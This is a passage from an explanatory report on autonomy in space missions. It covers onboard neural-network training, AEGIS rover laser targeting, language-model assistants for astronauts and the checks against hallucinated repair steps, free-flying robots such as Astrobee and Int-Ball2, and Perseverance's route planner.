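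The labels took up 172 kilobytes, while a finished set of network weights would have taken 6.5 megabytes. At the 1 kilobit per second that Deep Space 1 could receive, the labels would take 23 minutes to upload and the weights more than 14 hours. The saving applies only to the upload, because the satellite must first send pictures to Earth for people to label.

The trained network scored above 0.9, where 1 means its outlines match the human ones exactly. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Of the 40 pictures, the team set aside only two for checking progress and eight for the final test. The score is also an average for the Moon and the background. If the easy background scored 0.99, the Moon would need only 0.81 for an average of 0.9.

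The team ran 12 experiments in about a year, seven of which tested whether the satellite could keep the Moon in the centre of the picture. The network located the Moon, a Kalman filter combined that position with a prediction of the Moon's motion, and the ordinary attitude control turned the satellite. The network on InnoCube, by contrast, controlled the reaction wheels itself. The errors below are distances from the centre of an image 640 pixels wide, measured over the first three minutes of each run.

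| Date | Mean error (pixels) | Final error (pixels) | Settings and problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | none | none | The program crashed |
| 10 December | 167.8 | 197.2 | The Kalman filter's estimate diverged |
| 6 January 2026 | 199.7 | 188.1 | Corrections twice as large as intended; old images waiting in a queue |
| 9 January | 579.8 | 2,356.6 | Queue shortened; corrections still too large |
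| 10 January | 176.8 | 37.0 | Corrections at normal size; extra smoothing caused delay |
| 26 January | 7.4 | 4.0 | Corrections halved; smoothing off |
| 30 January | 13.5 | 1.2 | Same settings as on 26 January |

The error on 9 January exceeded the width of the image because, in some early runs, the software let the filter place the Moon outside the frame.

The oversized corrections came from a control gain that someone had accidentally set to 2. If the Moon was 10 pixels left of centre, the satellite turned as if it were 20 pixels left. Even with no delay, the Moon would end up 10 pixels to the right, and the next correction would send it back to the left. With a gain of one half, the error shrinks from 10 pixels to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. Smaller corrections also help when the images are slightly old, because the satellite may already have made part of the turn after taking them.

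Only the last two of the seven runs tracked the Moon well. As in the InnoCube tests, the satellite measured its error only against its own estimate, so the table would not show the error from an outline drawn too far to one side. Imperfect outlines caused small remaining swings. Many images also had streaks, probably because the Sun crossed the camera's view as the satellite turned. Recalibrating the camera more often reduced the streaks only modestly.

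The satellite could survive these failures because its antennas work in almost any attitude, the experimental computer usually ran for less than an hour at a time, and safe mode could turn that computer off. The team could therefore learn from five unsuccessful runs without risking the mission.

The Moon is an easy target in that a satellite can calculate its direction without looking for it. The flight shows that onboard training and pointing can work together, but not that a spacecraft can find something new. As Lupu and colleagues acknowledge, relying on human labels limits exploration, because people can't label a kind of object that no one has yet recognised.

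### AEGIS and the rover lasers

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), software developed at JPL, first selected camera targets for the Opportunity rover on Mars in 2010. It has routinely chosen rocks for Curiosity's laser since May 2016 and for Perseverance's since May 2022.

The laser turns a tiny spot of rock into glowing plasma, and the colours of the glow reveal its composition. Each spot is only 1 to 2 mm wide, so the instrument needs an exact target. Operators normally choose one from pictures taken after the latest drive. Perseverance usually receives commands once per sol, or Martian day, so a rover that arrives somewhere new at midday may have to wait until the next sol. AEGIS uses those hours as follows:

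1. The rover takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras.
2. A program called Rockster looks for edges, joins them and closes the gaps, which divides the picture into outlined objects. This is image segmentation without a neural network.
3. AEGIS measures each object's size, shape, brightness and distance.
4. It removes unsuitable objects, such as those too small for the laser or too close to the Sun's direction, and ranks the rest by a profile that scientists have set.
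5. It marks the centre of the best target and points the instrument there.

The whole process takes 150 to 450 seconds, according to NASA JPL. AEGIS can also correct the aim at a target that people have chosen. The rover's mast may be off by about 2 milliradians, which is 6 mm at a distance of 3 m, enough to miss a thin mineral vein. AEGIS finds the vein in a close-up image and adjusts the pointing.

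The published accuracy figures are for Curiosity and compare AEGIS with blind aiming, in which the rover fires in a preset direction regardless of what is there.

| Period | What counts as a success | AEGIS | Blind aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | The material scientists preferred | over 93% | about 24% |
| Sols 1343 to 2830 | The material scientists preferred | over 86% | under 20% |
| Sols 1343 to 2830 | Any rock or outcrop | over 90% | under 40% |

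This is a large advantage, although the 24% is an expected rate, not the result of a parallel trial. The figures also measure only whether AEGIS found the kind of material it was instructed to find, not whether a geologist would have picked the same rock.

Curiosity fired an average of 311 laser shots per sol after AEGIS was introduced, up from 255. This 22% increase is slightly less than the 25% that NASA JPL states, and other changes in the mission may have contributed to it.

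Perseverance now relies heavily on AEGIS when travelling. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes an 83-sol drive of 2.44 km during which the laser measured 112 targets, half chosen by AEGIS and half by the human team. AEGIS had selected 170 targets on Perseverance by late September 2024 and 293 by 11 May 2026, about six a month in both periods. On Curiosity, the total had reached 596.

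Early results can change a mission's plans. Measurements selected by AEGIS once showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry scientists wanted, so the Perseverance team moved on without stopping to take a sample. NASA points out that quick results can also reveal unusual rocks before the rover leaves.

The laser is strong enough to damage the rover, and pointing the instrument at the Sun could damage the instrument. AEGIS therefore rejects dangerous targets, and separate rover software also checks every command. If the arm or the wheels have moved since AEGIS chose a target, the rover abandons the observation. No AEGIS command on Perseverance has triggered the separate protections, which suggests that AEGIS's own checks work well.

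In a few cases AEGIS selected nothing, because every object was too small, out of range or at an uncertain distance. Once, Perseverance ended a self-steered drive on a slope with its cameras facing the low Sun, and the glare left no usable target. The operators planned later pictures in that campaign to face away from the west. AEGIS also sometimes mistakenly picks a patch of pale soil. Its standard profile selects for light-toned outcrop, and where the rocks are small, dark and few, the brightest object it outlines may be the ground between them.

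### Missed discoveries and biased selection

A preference for pale outcrop biases the rover's overall record of a route. If half the rocks are light and half are dark, but the rover chooses a light one nine times out of ten, its measurements will make the route look 90% light. Taking more measurements with the same profile would repeat the error. Scientists can partly correct it by counting light and dark rocks in the navigation images and weighting the laser results to match. The correction fails if the rover has measured no dark rocks, or if the scientifically important rocks look like all the others.

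Human selection has its own bias, because geologists also seek out rocks that interest them. On Perseverance, the choices made by scientists and by AEGIS can partly check each other, although scientists wrote the AEGIS profile and may share its blind spots. AEGIS has still led to surprises. Its targets gave Curiosity the highest chlorine reading its laser instrument had made until then, and gave Perseverance its first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system. These successes can't be used to estimate how many discoveries the rovers missed.

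To estimate what a selection system misses, a team needs some data that the system did not select. Blind laser shots are a poor way to find rock, but they provide such data because they hit whatever is in front of the rover. Choosing targets at random from the objects Rockster outlines would waste fewer shots on soil, but it would still exclude any rock that Rockster failed to outline.

A team can check the cloud filter in a similar way. In the smoke example, the faulty filter rejects about 194 of the 300 images, including nine with smoke. If the satellite uses five of its 100 transmission slots for randomly chosen rejects, the team will receive a rejected smoke image about once every four batches. The rejects will displace around four clear images per batch. Rarer mistakes take longer to find. If smoke made up 1% of the rejected images, the team would need to receive about 300 rejects for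 a 95% chance of seeing one with smoke, which would take 60 batches.

Shrinking each rejected image to a thumbnail with a tenth of its width and height would cut the data to about a hundredth, so all 194 would take up about as much space as two full images. A person could spot a large smoke plume in the thumbnails but might miss a small one. With dynamic targeting, the look-ahead pictures could serve the same purpose if the satellite kept them, since they may be the only record of the scenes it decided not to photograph. Checking rejected scenes will matter more for networks such as FAME, where one satellite's mistake could send others to the wrong place or leave a real fire without follow-up.

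Another approach is to search for anything unusual. JPL has run a detector on CogniSAT-6 that flags spectra unlike their surroundings, without a list of things to look for. Such a detector might catch a strange mineral or an unexpected fire that a filter with no category for it would discard. But smoke that covers most of an image would be part of the background, and the detector could miss it, as the cloud filter did.

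## Assisting the crew aboard a space station

Aboard a space station, software assistants answer the crew's questions, such as how to replace a pump, and free-flying robots move through the cabin to take photographs or inspect equipment. An assistant's mistake does harm only if an astronaut acts on it, so the safeguards mostly concern how people check answers. Free-flying robots can bump into a person or a switch on their own, and the safeguards against such collisions are largely physical.

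### From a spoken question to a spoken reply

Most new assistants use a language model, a program that composes text from patterns it learned from a large body of writing. Suppose an astronaut with both hands inside an equipment rack asks how to replace a leaking pump. A typical system takes five steps:

1. Speech recognition. A microphone records the question, and software turns it into text.
2. Retrieval. A search program looks for relevant passages in the station's manuals. It usually converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and picks the closest matches.
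3. Composition. The language model receives the question together with those passages and writes an answer.
4. Checks. Other software attaches the sources, asks for confirmation of risky steps or refuses to answer.
5. Speech. A synthesiser reads the answer aloud while a screen shows it.

A powerful enough computer can run all five steps on board. The crew then needs Earth only for updated manuals and for problems the manuals do not cover.

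CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion), the first such assistant in space, relied on computers on Earth for almost everything it said. Airbus built the ball-shaped robot, 32 cm wide and 5 kg in mass, for the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In November 2018 it worked with the astronaut Alexander Gerst for about 90 minutes in the station's Columbus module, according to DLR's *International Space Station* (2018). The robot steered itself, but IBM's Watson software produced its answers. According to SpaceDaily's *Crew assistant CIMON successfully completes first tasks in space*, the station's Wi-Fi and a satellite link carried recorded speech to IBM's cloud, where Watson turned it into text, interpreted it and sent back a spoken reply.

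Relay satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, so a question and its answer travel roughly 140,000 km in total. This takes half a second, which is tolerable in conversation. Near Mars, the delay would make conversation impossible. At any distance, a broken link would stop the assistant from answering.

CIMON flew to points that Gerst named, displayed procedures and played music. It did not learn by itself, so people had to load its knowledge beforehand. CIMON-2 followed in December 2019 with better microphones and a battery that lasted three hours instead of two. In July 2025, the astronaut Takuya Onishi controlled Int-Ball2, a Japanese camera robot, by speaking to CIMON, and used it to search for hidden objects such as a Rubik's Cube. IBM's *German, Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station* (2025) explains that CIMON recognised the commands and passed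 them to the other robot over the station's networks.

Most users have given favourable feedback, but almost seven years after CIMON's first session, a caption in NASA's *JAXA astronaut Takuya Onishi sets up the CIMON AI-powered robotic assistant* (2025) still describes it as a test of whether AI can relieve crews.

### Language models for astronauts

In July 2025, a cargo craft delivered an assistant called Wukong AI, named after the Monkey King of Chinese legend, to China's Tiangong station. China Daily (2025) reports that its developers started from a Chinese open-source model and added a knowledge base of aerospace flight standards. BOOM's *China Deploys AI Chatbot Wukong to Support Space Missions* reports that one part runs on the station for immediate help and another on the ground for deeper analysis. The crew would still have the onboard part if the link to the ground failed.

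The crew used Wukong AI for a six-and-a-half-hour spacewalk in August 2025. In Business Standard's *China's space station taikonauts now have an AI assistant*, Zou Pengfei of the China Astronaut Research and Training Center credits it with improving efficiency, fault handling, psychological support and coordination with the ground. These are an operator's claims about its own system, and the spacewalk is weak evidence for them because the same three astronauts had already completed two spacewalks without the assistant.

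Meta and the US technology company Booz Allen tested Space Llama, an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, on the International Space Station. Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025) explains that the model finds information in technical documents without a connection to Earth, and that the companies want it to replace paper manuals. It runs on Spaceborne Computer-2, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine aboard the station. Booz Allen had already put other generative AI software on that computer in the summer of 2024.

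Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station* that a test on 24 April 2025 found Space Llama "fully functional" and at Technology Readiness Level 8. On NASA's nine-level scale, level 8 means a complete system that has qualified for flight. In OrangeSlices AI's *Booz Allen and Meta Launch Space Llama*, Booz Allen's chief technology officer calls it a proof of concept. That description is safer, because a functional test shows that the model runs on the station's computer but not how often its answers are wrong, which an astronaut also needs to know.

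NASA and Google have built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a medical assistant for crews without a doctor on board. Google describes it as a proof of concept for clinical decision support. It leaves decisions to people. According to MeriTalk's *NASA and Google Launch Space Doctor AI Assistant*, it supports a designated crew medical officer or a flight surgeon. Red Hat, which supplies software for it, says researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center are testing it with a model that runs locally, so that it would still work without a connection to Earth.

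All these medical trials took place on the ground. *Google and NASA Test AI Medical Assistant for Deep Space Missions*, an AI News article, calls the early accuracy promising but gives no figures in its summary. A crew in low Earth orbit can normally talk to a flight surgeon, so an AI medical assistant is needed most on missions to the Moon and Mars, the use described in *NASA and Google test AI medical assistant for astronaut missions*.

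| Assistant | Function | Authority | Public evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMON | Conversation, procedures, voice control | Answers, and passes on an astronaut's commands | Demonstrations in orbit since 2018 | Experimental; active in July 2025, later use unclear |
| Wukong AI | Technical answers and planning help | Advises | Use during a spacewalk; operator's claims | Aboard Tiangong in August 2025, later use unclear |
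| Space Llama | Finding and summarising documents | Advises | One reported functional test in orbit | Proof of concept, later use unclear |
| NASA and Google's medical assistant | Help with diagnosis and treatment | Advises a medical officer or flight surgeon | Ground trials | Proof of concept, no known flight |

### How an invented repair step could do harm

Language models can produce statements that no source supports, a failure known as hallucination. Retrieval makes this less likely but does not prevent it, because the model still writes the answer itself. Take the leaking pump again, with an invented procedure:

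1. Switch off the pump.
2. Close the valves on both sides of it.
3. Wait until the pressure gauge reads zero.
4. Disconnect the hose.

Repair instructions on Earth often include draining the pipe, so the model might insert "open the drain valve" after step 2. On Earth, the water would run into a bucket, but in a weightless cabin, water under pressure would spray out and float about in drops that could short-circuit electronics or cling to the astronaut's nose and mouth. The invented step would be worded as confidently as the real ones.

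Source display puts each step next to the line of the manual it came from, so the astronaut can see that the draining step has no source. This check fails if the retrieval program has found the manual for a different pump, because every step will have a source but be wrong for this pump. The display therefore also needs to show the part number and revision, so the astronaut can compare them with the label on the pump.

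Confirming a hazardous step works best when the assistant asks for new information, because an astronaut can answer "Are you sure?" without thinking. For example, the assistant can ask for the pressure gauge reading before any step that opens a pipe. If the astronaut reports 2 bar, the pipe is still pressurised, and simple software can stop the procedure without relying on the language model. Engineers have to write the list of hazardous steps, since a model that invents a step may also fail to recognise it as dangerous.

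Under a refusal rule, the assistant gives no instructions unless it finds a sufficiently close match in the manuals. This causes few problems in low Earth orbit, because the crew can call mission control. Near Mars, the crew could close the valves while they wait for advice, but they could not delay treating a patient who cannot breathe. A medical assistant that refuses too readily could therefore also do harm.

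Booz Allen claims that built-in safeguards guarantee Space Llama will "never hallucinate" or respond to types of question outside its purpose. The claim about off-topic questions is plausible, at least for obvious cases, because a filter can reject a question about football. Preventing hallucination is far harder to guarantee. An answer may come from the right manual and still leave out an instruction to wait for the pressure to fall, and a topic filter would not catch the omission.

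### Overreliance, privacy and workload

Even good safeguards depend on how people use them. In simulated flight experiments since the 1990s, people using a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed faults that it failed to flag. Some followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. The participants included students and airline pilots, so the results are only indirect evidence about astronauts, who train on their equipment for years but also work tired and under time pressure.

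Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions on a mission and gets 10 wrong. If the crew compares every answer with its source and notices nine errors in ten, it will act on one wrong answer. After weeks of good answers, the crew might check only one in five, and would then act on about eight wrong answers. At two minutes each, checking all 200 takes 6 hours 40 minutes. If only 20 answers involve pressure, electricity or medicine, checking just those takes 40 minutes and covers the answers where an error is most likely to injure someone.

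Research with crews has so far concentrated on whether they like such assistants. Vatavu describes a trial of Harmony, a language-model assistant, with seven analog astronauts, people who live and work on Earth as a space crew would. They used it over four sessions, in ordinary surroundings and at the Mars Desert Research Station, and reported on their experience. Such reports are useful for design, but people may be satisfied with an assistant whose errors they have not noticed. To test for overreliance, researchers would need to plant wrong answers and count how many the crew followed.

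DLR also tried a chatbot, NealAI, with an astronaut in orbit. On 24 July 2025, it helped Jonny Kim with questions while he directed robots at a German test site from the station, according to Industrial Production's *ISS robotics experiment "Surface Avatar" successfully completed* (2025). Researchers could use a session like this to measure errors as well as convenience.

Privacy is a particular concern on a space station because the crew live there and cannot leave. *AI-Powered Astronaut Assistant Returns to Space with "Emotional Intelligence"* (Foley, 2019) describes CIMON-2's improved ability to analyse human emotion, which IBM and its partners wanted so that it could be "an empathetic companion". To analyse emotion, the robot has to observe the crew, and its recordings go to computers on Earth. CIMON has a mechanical button that takes it offline, while Int-Ball2 has lights that show when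 it is recording. The button gives astronauts more control, since a light only informs them. A medical assistant that runs locally could keep data about symptoms on board, but software design alone cannot determine who may read the records later. Astronauts who fear losing their next flight might hide symptoms from the assistant.

An assistant can also create work for the crew. IBM says astronauts spend about ten per cent of their working time taking photographs, or 48 minutes in an eight-hour day. One Astrobee experiment in 2025 took 35 minutes of crew time for setting up and packing away. If a camera robot needed as much, it would use up most of the time it saved. CIMON and the first Int-Ball both needed an astronaut to set them up. Int-Ball2 leaves and returns to its docking station without help, and it has taken over the yearly check of a fire indicator from the crew.

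Some of the crew's work moves to operators on the ground. Int-Ball2's operators plan its route as it flies. Because of procedural rules, even a simple command often takes one to three minutes to send and verify, which is too slow when an astronaut wants a different camera angle immediately.

### How Astrobee and Int-Ball2 fly

NASA has had three Astrobees on the station since 2019. Each is a 30 cm cube of about 10 kg that draws in cabin air with two fans and blows it out through 12 adjustable nozzles. A flight involves four tasks:

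1. Locating. A camera photographs the cabin, and software matches distinctive points, such as the corners of labels, with a stored map. Since the map gives the position of each point, the software can calculate where the camera is. Motion sensors fill the gaps between pictures.
2. Planning. Software calculates a path to the goal that avoids obstacles and stays within limits on speed and force.
3. Moving. A controller corrects departures from the plan, much as in attitude control, by adjusting the nozzles.
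4. Docking. The robot stops in front of its docking station, a second camera finds markers there, and the robot moves in slowly until it connects and recharges.

Astrobee's stored map goes out of date whenever the crew moves a bag or a cable. In early flights, the robot sometimes lost its position. Operators then had to steer it manually, and occasionally an astronaut carried it back to the dock. More frequent map updates and better software have reduced this problem.

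Int-Ball2, which the Japanese space agency JAXA has used in the Kibo module since 2023, is a 20 cm ball weighing about 3 kg. It builds a map as it flies by combining motion-sensor data with features tracked by a pair of cameras. Its 2017 predecessor navigated by fixed markers, which a passing astronaut could block, and its fans were so weak that air from the ventilation pushed it off course. Each of Int-Ball2's fans produces at least 20 times as much force.

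If something blocks its cameras, Int-Ball2 relies on its motion sensors alone. If the cameras remain unusable for long, the robot turns on the spot until it recognises part of its map, according to *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025). It can't wait long because small sensor errors soon produce large position errors. A false acceleration of 0.001 metres per second squared produces a position error that grows with the square of the time, reaching 5 cm after 10 seconds and 1.8 m after a minute. The flying area is about 1.5 by 6.4 by 1.7 m, according to *The ReSWARM Microgravity Flight Experiments* (2023), so after a minute the robot might calculate that it is on the other side of a wall.

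Errors also build up even when the cameras work. JAXA found errors of about 8% on longer and more complicated flights. If that means 8% of the distance flown, Int-Ball2 would be off by 40 cm, twice its width, after a 5 m route. Operators reduce the error by planning routes that return to places the robot has already mapped.

### Faster planning with a neural network

Flight computers plan paths slowly. On 13 February 2025, Stanford researchers used Astrobee to test a neural network that speeds up this planning. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) explains the method.

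The planner searches for the path that needs the least thrust while obeying the equations of motion, staying within speed and force limits, and keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. Obstacles make this difficult because a route to the left of a box and one to the right may each be better than any similar route, while the average of the two goes through the box. Rotation causes similar difficulties. The planner therefore starts from a guess and solves a simpler problem that is accurate only near that guess. The solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the path hardly changes.

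The planner usually starts with a straight line as its first guess, which is called a cold start. In a warm start, a neural network supplies the guess instead. The network learned from about 13,000 paths that the ordinary planner had solved on the ground. It takes 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an obstacle, and produces 76 numbers describing a complete movement. The planner then refines this movement and applies the safety limits, so the network never commands the robot directly.

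Astrobee flew 18 trajectories, each once with a cold start and once with a warm start, according to Stanford University. The planning times were:

| Type of movement | Cold start | Warm start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.3 s | 8.9 s | 7% longer |
| With rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s | 58% shorter |
| Round obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s | 51% shorter |
| Round unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s | 13% longer |

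Stanford University's headline gain of 50 to 60% in planning speed applies to the middle two rows. The robot saved between 1.5 and 7.3 seconds of calculation on trajectories that took more than a minute to fly. The time saved would be more valuable for a robot that had to replan constantly around moving people.

With unfamiliar obstacles, the network often proposed a path straight through them, which the planner then had to repair. This is good evidence for keeping the planner in charge. Banerjee and colleagues say both kinds of start led to the same final path, but their own figures do not quite support this. Warm starts lowered the average thrust cost from 0.57 to 0.39 with familiar obstacles and raised it from 0.58 to 0.65 with unfamiliar ones, so at least some of the paths must have differed.

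The obstacles existed only in software, so Astrobee could not hit them. The team also chose parts of the module with many visual features and minimised rotation, because Astrobee's position estimate tended to drift. Ground operators could abort a run and steer by hand, and a second, identically configured Astrobee was on standby in its dock. These precautions were reasonable for a first test, but they mean the results come from favourable conditions.

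### A neural network at the controls

Three months later, the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network control Astrobee's movements. The network replaced the ordinary controller in task 3 and set the force and torque directly. *LeLaR* reports that the InnoCube satellite was controlled in a similar way five months later.

*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network was trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 simulated copies of Astrobee at once. The network received the robot's speed, rotation rate and distance from its goal. It gained points for getting closer and lost them for moving fast. The training had 22 levels of difficulty, starting with a fixed half-metre move and gradually varying the goal, the orientation and the robot's mass.

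The gradual approach greatly improved the success rate in simulation. A network trained without it ended within 10 cm and 20 degrees of the goal in about 10% of attempts, compared with 92% for the network chosen for flight. An 8% failure rate is still high for a network tested in the same simulator in which it trained.

The flight on 27 May 2025 lasted about seven minutes. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, list eight manoeuvres:

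| Manoeuvre | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undocking, a move of 0.5 m | 1 | Completed |
| Turn of 20° | 2 | Completed |
| Straight move of 0.5 m | 1 | Completed |
| Approach to the dock | 2 | Completed |
| Docking | 2 | First attempt failed, second succeeded |

During the first docking attempt, Astrobee's position error exceeded a preset limit. The onboard software switched from the network to the ordinary controller, which held the robot still. This is a simple form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted controller. An operator then ordered a second attempt, and the robot docked while the link to the ground was down.

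Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. If they are right, the network, the monitor and the backup controller all depended on the same faulty estimate, a weakness that also contributed to the loss of Hitomi. On the station, however, the backup only had to hold a slow robot in place, and plenty of help was available.

The flight shows that a network trained in simulation can control a free-flyer, but provides little evidence about its reliability. Seven successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. The tolerance of 20 degrees was also lenient, since a robot that ignored a command to turn 20 degrees would be right at the limit for passing.

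The network did worse than the ordinary controller in simulation and on the ground. For the flight, Chapin and colleagues compared the network with an idealised simulation of the ordinary controller and again found that the network did worse. They expect learned controllers to be useful when conditions vary, for example when a robot picks up an object of unknown mass. This advantage has not appeared yet, as the ordinary controller performed about as well as the network in simulated undocking with up to 7 kg less mass. *Reinforcement Learning based 6-DoF Maneuvers for Microgravity Intravehicular Docking* (2025) applies the same kind of learning to Int-Ball2's docking, so far only in simulation.

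### Why a cabin is a forgiving place to test

Astrobee's maximum thrust is about 0.3 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 g on Earth. Even if a faulty controller kept the robot at full thrust along the whole 6.4 m of the flying area, it would hit the end wall with at most 0.3 × 6.4 = 1.9 joules, about the energy of a 1 kg bag dropped from 20 cm on Earth. Air resistance and the software's speed limit would reduce this energy.

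Weak thrust also makes the robot slow to stop, so low speed matters. At full thrust, Astrobee needs 67 cm to stop from 0.2 metres per second, but only 17 cm from 0.1 metres per second. Keep-out zones, which the robot must not enter, need a margin at least as wide as the stopping distance around switches, instruments and air vents. These zones give little protection when the robot's estimate of its position is wrong. For Int-Ball2, JAXA relied mainly on a shell that softens impacts and fans too weak to do damage. Because these work whatever the software does, the team can change the software without proving its safety from scratch each time.

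The crew is the last safeguard when a robot's equipment fails. Astronauts have replaced failed memory cards in the Astrobees' equipment, and one of the robots returned to Earth for repair. When a station is unoccupied, sometimes for months, no one is aboard to help.

| Problem | With a crew | On an empty station |
|---|---|---|
| The robot loses its position | An astronaut carries it to the dock | It must recover before its battery runs out, in three hours at most |
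| A memory card in the dock fails | An astronaut replaces it | The robot needs a second dock or a remote repair |
| Something looks different from last week | The crew has probably moved it | A part may have come loose, or a leak may have started |
| Smoke appears | People and fixed alarms can detect it | Fixed alarms detect it, but only a robot can go and look |

If a free-flying robot ran out of power, the station's ventilation would carry it along, perhaps until it blocked an air intake. Operators on Earth could steer a robot on an empty station in low Earth orbit, but a robot on a station near Mars would have to find its own way back.

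Some of a robot's work would be easier on an empty station, where bags and cables stay in place. Maps would remain accurate, and a detected change would be more likely to matter. *Multi-Agent 3D Map Reconstruction and Change Detection in Microgravity with Free-Flying Robots* (2023) describes surveys in which Astrobees photographed their surroundings to build a three-dimensional map and find changes. The surveys used images from the navigation camera because those from the sharper science camera were too large to transmit live. With no crew aboard, the robot could work more slowly and send the detailed pictures later.

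Such surveys and Int-Ball2's fire-indicator check show that free-flyers can do a caretaker's inspections. But they took place on a crewed station, so they do not show that a robot could keep itself working for months. Twice during Astrobee operations, the wired network connection at the dock failed, and work continued only because the robots could still receive commands over Wi-Fi. These failures suggest that a caretaker robot, with nobody aboard to replace a cable, needs backups for its communications, power supply and dock.

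## Planning and driving a rover's route

The signal delay prevents people on Earth from steering Perseverance directly. Instead, they choose where it goes and which ground it must avoid, and the rover finds its own way past most of the rocks in between.

### From orbital images to a parked rover

Planners begin with images of boulder fields, outcrops and sand ripples from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. They combine these with pictures from the rover's own cameras and lay out waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts its next set of instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 m apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

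Planners also mark keep-out zones. The rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, recognises obstacles by their shape, so it copes well with large rocks and steep slopes. According to NASA, it does not detect sand, so people have to mark sandy areas on its map. Planners then run the commands through a simulation and send them to Mars over the Deep Space Network.

During a self-steered drive, the rover repeats a short cycle:

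1. It photographs the ground with a pair of cameras and calculates distances from the differences between the two pictures. Each look yields about 600,000 points, according to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*.
2. It adds the points to a height map and works out how steep and rough the ground is.
3. It chooses a path and drives only the first part of it, either 1 m along an arc or 30 degrees of a turn on the spot.
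4. It measures its actual movement by visual odometry, which tracks features such as pebbles between successive pictures.
5. It compares that movement with the distance its wheels rolled. If they slipped more than the planners allow, it stops and waits for new commands.

The cycle ends when the rover reaches the last waypoint, runs out of time or breaks a limit. The working day is short because the motors must warm up in the morning and glare from the low Sun interferes with the cameras in the afternoon. But the rover can drive on days when nobody is planning. On sols 350 to 352 it covered 509.75 m from a single set of commands.

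### How the planner scores a path

Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe the planner, ENav, as it stood before landing. Perseverance cannot change its steering angle while it rolls, so every path consists of turns on the spot and arcs of constant curvature. By default, the planner combines 14 starting turns (one of which is no turn at all) with 11 possible arcs of 3 m, followed by another 11:

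14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 m ahead

It gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of three parts:

cost = time for steering and turning + difficulty of the ground + cheapest route from the path's end to the goal

The second part depends mainly on tilt and roughness. Extreme tilt or a keep-out zone makes the cost infinite. Ground the rover has not yet seen has a higher cost than known flat ground, but the planner can still route the rover across it.

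The planner ranks the paths by penalty and checks them for safety, starting with the lowest. At regular intervals along a path, a program called ACE finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could touch. It uses these heights to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the rover's belly. If any of them breaks a limit, the planner rejects the path. Otherwise, ACE adds a penalty based on how close the rover would come to the limits.

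Here is an example with invented costs:

| Path | Steering | Ground | Rest of route | Sum | ACE result | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 6 | 50 | 56 | Belly too close to a rock | Rejected |
| Slightly left | 2 | 7 | 51 | 60 | Safe, adds 6 | 66 |
| Slightly right | 2 | 9 | 52 | 63 | Safe, adds 1 | 64 |
| Turn, then right | 8 | 5 | 54 | 67 | Not checked | – |

The planner picks the path slightly to the right. It can ignore the last path, whose score is already above 64. But if it had run out of time after two checks, it would have gone left. *MLNav* (2022) points out that the planner may miss the best path because it stops checking at a cut-off.

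The cut-off is necessary because each ACE evaluation takes an estimated 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor. Checking every path at 25 cm intervals would take about 22,000 evaluations and more than three minutes. If the planner has not finished when the rover completes its current move, the rover has to stand still, which the engineers call overthinking. In simulations of complex terrain, this happened in 20% of planning cycles.

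ACE estimates clearance cautiously, but it lets the rover straddle a rock if there is enough room beneath the rover. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) used simulations to compare a planner using ACE with an older planner and an ideal one that used the exact clearance. With rocks covering 10% of the ground, the older planner's routes were 33% longer than a straight line, and the ACE planner's were almost straight. At 20%, the older planner found no route, the ACE planner's routes were 33% longer than a straight line, and the ideal planner's were only 3% longer. ACE's caution therefore made routes much longer where rocks were dense.

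None of this involves machine learning, but Abcouwer and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the results of ACE's checks from the height map. It was 95.3% accurate on terrain it had not trained on. They used it only to sort the paths better, and ACE still checked them. A wrong prediction could therefore waste time or lead to a longer route, but it could not make ACE accept an unsafe path.

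The planner's limits on tilt and clearance matter as much as its route search. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) reports that the planner at first allowed a tilt of only 16 degrees, based on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure dune sand. This was enough for nearly all of the crater floor, but steeper slopes and denser rocks ruled out AutoNav driving from 20 March to 24 May 2024. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that the team has since run thousands of simulations, raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees and cut the required belly clearance to 20 cm.

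### How much of the driving is autonomous

Maimone and colleagues break down the distance driven up to sol 1710, 11 December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Steers round obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 93 m/h |
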